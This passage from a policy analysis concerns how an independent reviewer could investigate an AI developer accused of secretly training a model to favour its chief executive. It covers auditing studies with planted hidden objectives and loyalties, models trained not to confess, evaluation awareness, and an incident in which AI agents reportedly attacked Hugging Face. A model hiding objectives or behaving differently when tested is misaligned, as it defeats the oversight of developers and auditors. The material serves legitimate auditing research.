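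Tests can also miss a real bias. A model might favour the chief executive only when a particular phrase appears, or only for certain users, as in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. Apollo Research lists "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limits of testing a finished model. A model that can do this might behave neutrally in tests but not in normal use. Using prompts copied from the company's real work would reduce the problem but not remove it.

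### Experiments with planted objectives

The best-known trial of these methods is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, including a tendency to give higher marks to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited others that this training had not covered, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

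The teams had three days to find the objective, which they weren't told. Three teams could examine the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. All three found the objective, using a mix of data searches, behavioural tests and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. One interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into patterns that researchers can try to label. The fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find the objective.

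This is good evidence that access matters, but the trial was small, and the teams differed in their members as well as their access. The training data also contained documents that openly described the flaws, whereas someone planting a loyalty in secret would probably be more careful. The teams examined only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so the trial provides no estimate of how often skilled investigators would wrongly accuse an innocent developer. In the earlier probability example, that error rate mattered as much as the detection rate.

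*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) used many more models, 56 in total. The researchers planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in them, including secret loyalties to particular countries, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that questioned the model, especially ones that used another AI model to generate a wide variety of prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but less.

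Questioning worked far worse in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, probably because even varied prompts would seldom trigger a loyalty that the model shows only to certain users. Sheshadri and colleagues found that planted behaviours were harder to uncover when models learned them from example conversations rather than documents, and harder still after more training not to confess them.

A reviewer at the engineer's company would already know that the model supposedly favours the chief executive, so they could search the training data for the executive's name, companies and political causes, and write test questions about them. The data search could fail if someone had removed the relevant examples or written them without naming anyone. The experiments suggest using every available method, and they give much more reason to trust a finding that the model is loyal to someone than a finding that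 it is not.

### The access METR asked for

METR set out what investigators would need in a proposal of 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations;
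- read complete transcripts of what happened, or use the environments in which it happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For a deeper investigation, METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. This would be the most direct way to show that particular data made the model favour the chief executive. Retraining a leading model from scratch would be far too expensive, but if the suspected training was a short final stage, the reviewer might need to repeat only that stage.

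METR wrote its list for models that act against their developer's wishes, so in the engineer's case a reviewer would also want access logs, storage records and the chief executive's messages. The investigators OpenAI admitted in August couldn't run the main model, so they had less access than METR had asked for.

The dates an inspection covers also matter. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing press reports, complained to OpenAI that the company had given the investigators data on only one week of the agents' operation. Wijk and colleagues give a longer formal period, though most of their transcripts came from that week. The letter added that researchers had since discovered nearly 20,000 posts, and it suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. An inspection limited to the dates the engineer knew about could miss earlier use in the same way.

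METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. To investigate the engineer's accusation, the reviewer might preserve all the evidence on the first day, report within a few weeks on who had used the model, and take longer to establish how the company had trained it.

### Proving which model produced an output

All these tests assume that the developer has handed over the version of the model the engineer complained about. A dishonest developer could supply a clean version instead. Cryptography could make this substitution harder by tying each output to the model that produced it.

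The simplest method is a signed certificate. *Verifiable AI inference* (vrypan, 2026) describes one that records the model's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. As vrypan points out, the certificate proves only that the signer claims the named model did the work. In the engineer's case, the signer could be the company under suspicion.

A stronger method is a mathematical proof that a specific model turned a specific input into a specific output. One kind, the zero-knowledge proof, can do this without revealing the model's weights, which would suit a company worried about trade secrets. But existing proof systems can add hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the strongest models are much larger.

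Researchers have therefore looked for checks that need less computation. *TOPLOC* describes how to save small "fingerprints" of a model's internal calculations as it writes. Someone with a copy of the model can later use them to check whether anyone changed the model or the prompt. This takes a fraction of the original computation. Such a check must allow for small differences, because two machines can round the same calculation differently.

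The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems takes another approach with CommitLLM, in which the provider makes a cryptographic commitment to its work that a customer can later audit. Its developers argue that a provider can fool statistical fingerprints and that full proofs take too much computation for everyday use. They designed it for models whose weights are public, so a reviewer of an unreleased model would probably need access to the weights.

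If the developer had saved fingerprints from the start, the reviewer could check which saved version of the model had produced a suspicious output. This would expose a substituted model. It would do much less to settle the allegation of private use, because someone running a copy of the model outside the normal systems could avoid creating fingerprints. The developer would also have to adopt the method before an accusation arose, since nobody can add reliable fingerprints to old outputs.

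### What an inspection could confirm, refute or leave open

| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it | What could remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive used the unreleased model privately | Logs, job records and files on the chief executive's devices that agree | Proof that someone else carried out the sessions the engineer described | Whether there was other use that left no trace |
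| The purpose was political | Prompts, outputs or matching campaign documents | Prompts that show ordinary testing or company work | The purpose, if only the times of use survive |
| Someone deliberately avoided the logs | Messages or system changes that switched logging off | A documented fault or routine deletion that explains the gap | The reason for an unexplained gap |
| The model favours the chief executive | A repeated bias towards the chief executive but not towards other executives | An equal bias towards any boss would refute the specific behaviour the engineer noticed | Whether a rare phrase or situation triggers a hidden loyalty |
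| Training at the company caused the bias | The bias appears between two saved versions and disappears when the reviewer repeats the training without the suspect data | The same bias in versions from before the suspected training | The cause, if the company has deleted earlier versions or data |
| The chief executive ordered the training | Instructions from the chief executive, supported by job records or testimony | Reliable evidence that someone else ordered it without the chief executive's knowledge | Who gave the order, if it was spoken and witnesses disagree |

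## Keeping an inspection confidential without burying its result

The third premise of the argument for interim review is that an inspection can stay confidential without anyone suppressing its result. This is probably possible, but only if officials decide separately how long each part of the inspection stays secret.

### Four secrets

| Secret | Whom it protects | Whom it may harm |
|---|---|---|
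| That an inspection is happening | An innocent developer, and anyone who needs the evidence to survive | Customers and investors who go on trusting a company under suspicion |
| Who made the accusation | The engineer | A developer that can't show the accuser has a grudge |
| What the reviewer saw | The developer's trade secrets and its users' privacy | Outsiders who want to check the reviewer's reasoning |
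| What the reviewer concluded | An innocent developer, but also a guilty one | People the model could harm, and the next engineer deciding whether to speak up |

The developer will learn of the inspection when the reviewer arrives, so it only has to be kept from them until someone has preserved the evidence. Keeping it from the public takes longer and is harder. An attorney general who denies inspecting one developer and then declines to comment on another has more or less revealed that the second is being inspected. The only safe policy is to decline to comment on every developer, inspected or not. A publicly traded developer might also have to tell investors about an inspection that could affect its share price.

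Withholding the engineer's name may not protect the engineer. If only five people knew about the suspected training run and the reviewer first asks for its records, the chief executive can guess who talked. The reviewer could disguise the target by asking for records of several training runs, but this conflicts with the narrow orders that German courts prefer. A reasonable compromise would be to preserve a wide range of records and let the reviewer read only the relevant ones.

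### Who can read a monitor's report

US courts have considered the secrecy of monitors' reports in two main disputes. One concerned the bank HSBC, which signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement in 2012 after $881 million in drug money passed through its US business. The agreement required a monitor, whose reports were to stay private. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017), the trial judge, John Gleeson, approved the agreement on condition that he could supervise how the parties carried it out.

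In April 2015 prosecutors told Gleeson that the monitor thought HSBC was acting in good faith but moving too slowly in places. Senior managers in one part of the bank had also failed to cooperate properly with internal compliance reviews. Gleeson ordered prosecutors to give him the full report. Hubert Dean Moore Jr., who had complained about HSBC to a consumer regulator, then wrote that the report might be relevant to his complaint. Gleeson treated the letter as a request to publish the report.

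Prosecutors and HSBC both objected that publication would make the monitor less effective and show criminals the weak points in the bank's controls. A report on gaps in an AI developer's logging would raise the same concern. Gleeson thought he could address the concern in HSBC's case by redacting the report and keeping five of its six appendices sealed. He justified publication on the grounds that he needed the report to supervise the agreement and that the public has a qualified right to see documents a court relies on.

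The Second Circuit reversed Gleeson's decision in July 2017 without deciding whether the risks of publication outweighed the benefits. It held that he had no general power to supervise the agreement, so the report was not relevant to any work his court had to do. Judge Pooler agreed with the result but called on Congress to give judges explicit supervisory powers, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report*.

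The Second Circuit distinguished two earlier cases in which it had recognised a public right of access. One involved a court officer investigating corruption in a union, and the other involved consultants checking conditions at two correctional facilities in Erie County, New York. In both, a judge was overseeing compliance with a settlement and needed the reports to do so.

How confidential a report stays depends heavily on who receives it. If a judge appoints a reviewer and supervises the work, the public will probably have a presumptive right to read the report, though the judge can seal it for good reason. If the reviewer reports only to an attorney general, the report is easier to keep confidential but also easier to bury.

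The public can still request a federal agency's copy under the Freedom of Information Act, which the Second Circuit mentioned as the proper route. 100Reporters, a nonprofit news organisation, had already tried this to get records of the monitorship at the German company Siemens. Siemens pleaded guilty in a foreign bribery case in 2008 and hired Theodore Waigel as its monitor. He made more than 150 recommendations over four years, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2018). 100Reporters asked the Justice Department for the records in 2013 and sued after the department refused.

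Siemens and Waigel joined the case to oppose disclosure. Siemens argued that the reports contained confidential business information. Courthouse News reported that Waigel, who had promised Siemens confidentiality, argued that publication would damage his reputation and make companies less open with future monitors. The main argument for access is that, without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether a monitor did a good job or whether prosecutors acted on the monitor's findings. Glencore's early release from monitoring raised this problem.

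100Reporters won a partial victory after four years of litigation. Its lawyers, DWT (2018), say the ruling established that the government can release certain kinds of documents that companies provide to show compliance. Inside Government Contracts (2018), a law firm's blog, warned companies that a monitor's work plans and other work product may be open to disclosure. A reviewer may therefore be unable to keep a promise of complete secrecy to a developer.

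In 2019, the Supreme Court made such requests harder in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that an agency can withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy, even if disclosure wouldn't cause substantial competitive harm. The federal act doesn't cover state attorneys general, whose records fall under their own states' laws. A legislature that created interim review would do better to specify what stays confidential, and until when, than to leave those questions to years of litigation.

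### The False Claims Act seal

The False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the federal government, already lets an insider make an accusation in secret. The insider files a lawsuit on the government's behalf and gives the government substantially all the important evidence. The court keeps the complaint sealed for at least 60 days, and the insider can't serve it on the company until the court orders it. Meanwhile the government investigates and can demand documents and testimony. It then either takes over the case or leaves the insider to pursue it alone. A successful insider usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and the law forbids employers to retaliate.

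Sixty days is rarely enough, but the government can ask the judge for more time if it shows good cause. The US attorney's office in Philadelphia has said that cases the government joins or settles usually stay sealed for at least two years. A judge can also partially lift the seal, for example to let the government show the company the complaint and discuss a settlement.

Some judges have complained that the government treats these extensions as routine. During a long seal, the alleged fraud may continue, witnesses may forget details, and a company that doesn't know about the case may discard evidence that would have cleared it. The American Civil Liberties Union and others argued that the seal violated the Constitution by hiding court records and silencing whistleblowers. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2011, partly because the seal is temporary and insiders can still talk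 about the underlying fraud as long as they don't reveal the lawsuit.

The seal is not very secure either. Two insurance claims adjusters accused State Farm of passing off wind damage from Hurricane Katrina as flood damage so that a federal programme would pay for it, and their lawyer sent details of the sealed case to journalists. State Farm wanted the case dismissed, but in 2016 the Supreme Court held unanimously that breaching the seal doesn't require that. The Court saw the seal mainly as protection for the government's investigation, so a company can't count on it to protect its reputation.

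The engineer probably couldn't use the Act, which covers fraud involving government money, unless the developer had deceived a government customer. But a legislature could copy the secret filing, the written evidence and the judge's control over extensions for interim review. It would need to change the rule on unsealing, because courts normally unseal the complaint even when the government declines to take it up, which publishes the insider's name and an accusation that may be false. The legislature could let unsupported accusations stay sealed and set a firm limit on extensions.

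### Inspecting secret code

Lawyers in US patent and copyright cases often have to examine source code that the other side regards as its most valuable secret. The judge usually issues a protective order, which limits who can see the code and what they can do with it. The federal court that covers Silicon Valley publishes a model order that many litigants adapt:

- The owner puts the code on a secured computer in a secured room, with no connection to the internet or other computers.
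- The other side names its outside experts and discloses their recent employers and clients, so the owner can object before they see anything.
- The experts can't copy the code to their own devices. They can ask for paper copies of limited portions that they reasonably need for the case.
- The other side records who has inspected the code.

Court orders often let the code's owner watch the experts during an inspection to make sure they don't copy anything. The orders may also bar people who have seen the code from helping to write patents in the same field for a couple of years. Anyone who breaks the rules risks punishment for contempt of court.

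These rules show that direct competitors can examine each other's secrets under supervision, so an AI developer would find it hard to argue that no outsider could safely inspect its systems. But an expert can read code on an ordinary computer, while a reviewer in the engineer's case would have to run a large model and search enormous amounts of training data. That requires powerful machines, which the developer would normally supply and maintain.

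The New York Times ran into this difficulty in its copyright suit against OpenAI. OpenAI set up virtual machines on which the newspaper's experts could search its training data. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search data from one of the machines, and that their team would have to redo a week's work. The lawyers had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper had requested.

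A chief executive under suspicion would have more reason to interfere, and could learn a lot by seeing what the reviewer searched for. The developer could still host the machines, but the reviewer should control the administrator accounts and the search history. The developer's staff would then check only the material the reviewer wanted to take away, and a judge could settle any disagreement about it.

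### The reviewer's own security

A developer also has to trust the reviewer to protect its secrets from theft. METR (2026) describes how it does this. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what the model writes. Staff call such a model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

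METR's policy also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries shown on screens outside meeting rooms. Under the policy, staff shouldn't even confirm that METR has no access to a particular model, because people could then work out which models it can access.

These precautions didn't prevent two security incidents, which METR (2026) disclosed that August. In March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app with a flaw that silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key, and used the key to consume about $600,000 of AI credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own experiments routinely produce heavy use and strange errors.

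In May hackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their login details. They seemed to want money, and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. Anyone who found the bug could have read unpublished test results, including some from sensitive models that should not have been in that database. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had exploited it.

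METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. In March, the limits on access meant that the researcher had no sensitive material for the attacker to steal. The limits failed in May, and METR was protected partly by luck. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public website from its internal systems.

METR deserves credit for publishing this, and a developer with thousands of employees may well have had worse incidents. But a reviewer's loss of an unreleased model could do far more harm than the chief executive's alleged speechwriting. The model should therefore stay on the developer's premises. The reviewer could take away encrypted copies of the relevant logs and messages, which would be much less useful to a thief than the model.

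### Employees who talk to the reviewer

A reviewer needs employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team in autumn 2026 may have made employees more reluctant to help. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

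OpenAI said an investigation had found that the dismissed researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information. Forlini noted that the company did not link the dismissals to its communication with METR. But a spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which suggests that such sharing was at least part of the complaint.

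The three researchers published a letter on 8 October denying that they had leaked information to the press or dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, Balesni consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

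Wang, whose account doesn't involve METR, said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

Later in October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI regarded Signal as an unapproved channel but said its use wasn't the only reason it dismissed them.

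No independent investigator is known to have checked either account. OpenAI may have genuinely objected to how Korbak shared information, and Korbak may have believed he was following the rules. The letter says the company's policies were still "being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. It also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The researchers have an interest in saying so, but an employee who saw METR's main contact lose his job could easily decide to say as little as possible to the next reviewer.

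An order for an interim review should set the rules for how employees share information with the reviewer in advance. It could authorise employees to give the reviewer any relevant company information through a channel the reviewer controls, and forbid the developer from monitoring that channel or punishing anyone for using it. The reviewer should keep a record of every message. Disappearing messages protect a source from the employer, but they also destroy the evidence that the source shared only what was necessary. The reviewer could also interview many people who probably know nothing, so that being interviewed doesn't identify anyone as the accuser.

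### A layered report

Different people need different amounts of information from the inspection, so the reviewer could report to them separately. The attorney general would get the unredacted report and evidence. The developer would get a summary that left out anything that could identify the engineer. The public would get a short statement by a date fixed before the inspection began. If the reviewer found an imminent danger, they would have to warn the attorney general immediately.

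The summary should go to directors who don't depend on the chief executive. They could correct factual errors and point out trade secrets, but shouldn't be able to change the conclusions. The full report might be due after 30 days, the directors' response two weeks later, and the public statement after 90 days.

The public statement is the hardest part to design, because naming a developer after a single confirmation could easily harm an innocent company. By the fixed date, the attorney general should have to sue, close the case or ask a judge for one short extension. Only a lawsuit would normally make the developer's name public, though a cleared developer could choose to publish the result.

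For closed cases, the attorney general could publish yearly totals showing how many inspections confirmed the accusation, refuted it or left it unresolved. The totals would show whether the office kept closing cases after inspections had confirmed the accusation. If there were only one or two inspections a year, however, journalists might guess which developers were involved.

Even with fixed dates, an attorney general could bury a confirmed accusation to help a political ally. To make this harder, the reviewer could deposit a sealed copy of the full report with a court. Under the reasoning in the HSBC case, filing a document doesn't by itself open it to the public, but the document might become presumptively public if a judge used it to decide on an extension. The legislature would have to specify how long the seal lasts. The reviewer should also be free to announce that a deadline had passed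 or that the developer had withheld evidence, much as Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits on its work at OpenAI.

The duty to warn needs a clear trigger, such as serious harm likely to happen before the full report is due. If the reviewer found that the chief executive was about to use a secretly altered model in an election the following week, a report in 30 days would be too late. A vague trigger might lead cautious reviewers to warn about every anomaly. But a mistaken warning does little damage if it stays within the attorney general's office, so a reviewer who is unsure should give the warning.

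Each additional person who knows about an inspection makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18% if 20 people know and about 45% if 60 do. This is a good reason to keep the team small and the inspection short. The attorney general should also have a statement ready in case of a leak, explaining that an inspection is not a finding and that nobody has yet confirmed the accusation.

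## What makes a reviewer independent and effective

The fourth premise of the argument for interim review is that the reviewer can be independent and competent. A reviewer is independent if neither the company nor the court, agency or prosecutor that appointed the reviewer can reward or punish the reviewer for what the report says. Independence from both matters in the engineer's case, because an attorney general who is running for office may want a confirmation as badly as the chief executive wants a clean report.

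An independent reviewer may still be incompetent. For example, a retired judge with no conflicts of interest could easily overlook a doctored log. Public trust is a separate matter, since people may believe a famous firm that did poor work or doubt a careful reviewer who seems too close to the industry. While an inspection stays confidential, the reviewer mainly has to convince the attorney general, but a developer that wants to publish a clean report also needs the public to believe it.

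### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on independence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a system in which highly polluting plants hire and pay their own auditors. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

As safeguards, the system barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

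Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and put the other 233, chosen at random, under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
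- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers measured the auditors' honesty by comparing their readings with engineers' readings from the same plants. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

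| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, false reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the false reports came largely from the incentives and not from a few dishonest firms. An attorney general who chose reviewers of good character but let the developer hire and pay them could still get bad reports.

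The plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations, so honest audits gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to pollute less.

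Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Higher pay alone probably would not have, because auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually learn to collude with the engineers who check them. According to J-PAL, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the plants nor the regulator can choose the auditor.

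The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other industries. The problem they found probably carries over, since an AI developer has at least as much reason as a dye factory to prefer a lenient reviewer. The solution is harder to copy, because very few people can inspect a leading AI developer and no instrument can measure secret loyalty. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, and an engineer could check an auditor by taking another sample of the same water.

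### Why corporate monitors are hard to study

Nobody has run a comparable trial of corporate monitors. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Justice Department used them. *Corporate Crime* (2009), GAO's testimony that November, concluded that prosecutors had followed the department's guidance when selecting monitors, but that the department should explain its role in disputes between monitors and companies more clearly. Following the selection guidance does not ensure that monitors prevent crime, and in a report the next month GAO said the department should evaluate whether deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements were effective.

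Most academic work on monitorships concerns how they should operate. *The Corporate Monitor* (2007), by Vikramaditya Khanna and Timothy Dickinson, compares the terms of monitors' appointments, draws on interviews with monitors, and recommends what powers and duties they should have. It does not measure whether monitored companies broke the law less often. In *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023), Veronica Root Martinez argues that authorities should publish more about how monitorships turn out. Until authorities do so, researchers will have trouble collecting even basic data.

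Figures on repeat offending are little help in judging whether monitors work. In October 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before, but that range can't be used to tell whether companies with monitors reoffended more or less often than the rest.

Even with full records, comparing companies that had monitors with those that didn't would mislead. Prosecutors impose monitors on companies whose compliance programmes they distrust, so those companies are more likely to offend again with or without a monitor. Monitors may also uncover offences that would otherwise go undetected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor cuts the share of high-risk companies that reoffend from 40% to 30%, and that the authorities catch 90% of reoffenders with monitors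 but only half of those without. The recorded rate would then be 27% for high-risk companies with monitors and 20% for those without, even though monitors reduced reoffending.

| Group of 100 companies | Companies that offend again | Companies caught |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, with a monitor | 30 | 27 |
| High risk, no monitor | 40 | 20 |
| Low risk, no monitor | 16 | 8 |

The monitors prevented ten companies from offending again, yet the monitored group has by far the worst record. A researcher who compared it with the low-risk companies would conclude that monitors more than tripled repeat offending. Assigning monitors at random would make the groups alike, but monitors would still appear harmful, because the monitored group's figure would be 27 and the other group's 20. The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by measuring pollution themselves at plants in both groups, but researchers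 can't measure bribery that way.

A trial would also need far more companies than prosecutors have ever monitored. Researchers would need about 350 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%. Corporate Crime Reporter wrote in November 2009 that the GAO had counted 45 monitors in total.

The statistics therefore can't show how well monitors work, though they most likely work unevenly. Individual cases are more useful for judging interim review, because later evidence sometimes shows whether a reviewer got the facts right.

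### Facebook's privacy assessor

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. Their settlement became a final order in 2012 and required an independent assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald, and the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process.

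PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" (Associated Press, *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks*, 2018). EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the report, pointed out that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had by then harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users. The data came from people who took a personality quiz and from their Facebook friends. Facebook already knew about the misuse when PwC reported, but Associated Press could not establish whether Facebook had told PwC.

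In a July 2019 complaint, the Department of Justice (2019) alleged that Facebook went easier on app developers who broke its data rules if they were worth more money to it, and never told its assessor. Internal documents from 2013 described a plan to cut off data to apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed it. Facebook settled the case for $5 billion without a trial.

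*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains that Facebook and Google used attestations, in which management states that its controls are adequate and the assessor looks for evidence to support that statement. Management also chooses the criteria. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to letting an athlete design the high-jump bar.

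Gray worked from redacted assessments, and the contracts between the assessors and the companies were secret, so PwC may have done more than the public could see. But PwC also approved Google's privacy programme in 2012, and the FTC took action that year only after the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*.

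Chopra (2019), then an FTC commissioner, objected to the $5 billion settlement in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*. He noted that Facebook's violations took place while PwC was evaluating it, and he blamed the incentives of monitors paid by the companies they monitor. He also wrote that Facebook had resisted giving the FTC documents from chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's files. An assessor hired by Facebook would have had even less chance of getting them, and the engineer's accusation depends on that kind of record.

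An assessor with no ties to Facebook would probably also have missed the special treatment if they had checked only the company's written controls. The 2019 settlement addressed both the lack of independence and the narrow checks. It lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor, who must gather facts independently and can't rely mainly on what management says (FTC, 2019). It also bars Facebook from misleading the assessor.

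The first assessor under these rules, the consultancy Protiviti, was more critical. It found gaps and weaknesses and concluded that Facebook had moved too slowly in several areas (MLex, *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*). Facebook confirmed in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021) that the report went to the FTC, the Justice Department and an independent committee of the board.

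This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new rules worked. Protiviti was assessing the first six months of a large new programme, when any assessor would expect to find gaps, and it started work after a scandal had made everyone less willing to trust Facebook. Facebook and the FTC also redacted the details of some of Protiviti's criticisms.

### Apple's ebooks monitor

Apple had the opposite complaint about its monitor. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote ruled that Apple had led a conspiracy with five publishers to fix ebook prices. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to assess the company's antitrust compliance programme.

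*Appeals court scolds Apple monitor, but does not remove him* (Roberts, 2015) reported that Bromwich billed $138,432.40 for his first two weeks. Apple complained that he charged more than $1,000 an hour despite lacking antitrust expertise, wanted to interview executives without their lawyers, and had sided with the Justice Department lawyers who were suing it. The Wall Street Journal mocked him for asking to interview people such as Jony Ive, Apple's head of design, who had nothing to do with ebooks.

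Apple asked the courts to disqualify Bromwich. In May 2015 the Second Circuit refused, although it called some of his conduct "the opposite of best practice". It thought his fees could tempt him to prolong and expand the job, and that Apple could either put up with this or complain about someone who acted for a powerful court. The judges called the arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances." They left him in place because they had limited power to intervene at that stage and because an earlier ruling had narrowed what he could do.

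Apple had an interest in a cheap and timid monitor, and not all its objections were strong. Employees may speak more freely without company lawyers in the room, which could be essential in the engineer's case. Apple's complaint that the monitor sided with the Justice Department is more serious, because a reviewer who helped the attorney general prepare a lawsuit halfway through an inspection would have a stake in finding problems.

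The monitorship may still have done some good. In October 2015 the Justice Department advised Cote not to extend it, because Apple's antitrust training and policies had improved, though nobody can say how much of that improvement was due to Bromwich. The department also complained that Apple had never cooperated properly with him.

PwC had a financial incentive to do too little work, to keep its client happy, while Bromwich had an incentive to do too much, because he earned more the longer he stayed. Changing who appoints the reviewer would have helped with PwC's incentive but not with Bromwich's.

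### Conditions that an order could require

These cases suggest seven conditions that a legislature or judge could write into an order for interim review. Somebody could check each one before or during the inspection.

| Condition | What the order could require | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chance decides among qualified candidates, and the developer can object only to a conflict of interest | Gujarat's auditors became more honest under rules that included random assignment. Facebook chose PwC. |
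| Pay | A fund that the developer doesn't control pays a fixed fee, whatever the result | Flat fees from a central fund were part of the Gujarat package. Hourly fees soured Apple's monitorship. |
| Tenure | The appointment lasts until the reviewer has reported, and the reviewer can't work for the developer for a year afterwards | Glencore's monitorship ended 15 months early. |
| Removal | Only a judge can remove the reviewer, and must give reasons | Prosecutors removed Glencore's monitor without explaining what the monitor had found. |
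| Expertise | The reviewer passes a practical test | Engineers on Microsoft's technical committee found serious gaps in its documentation. |
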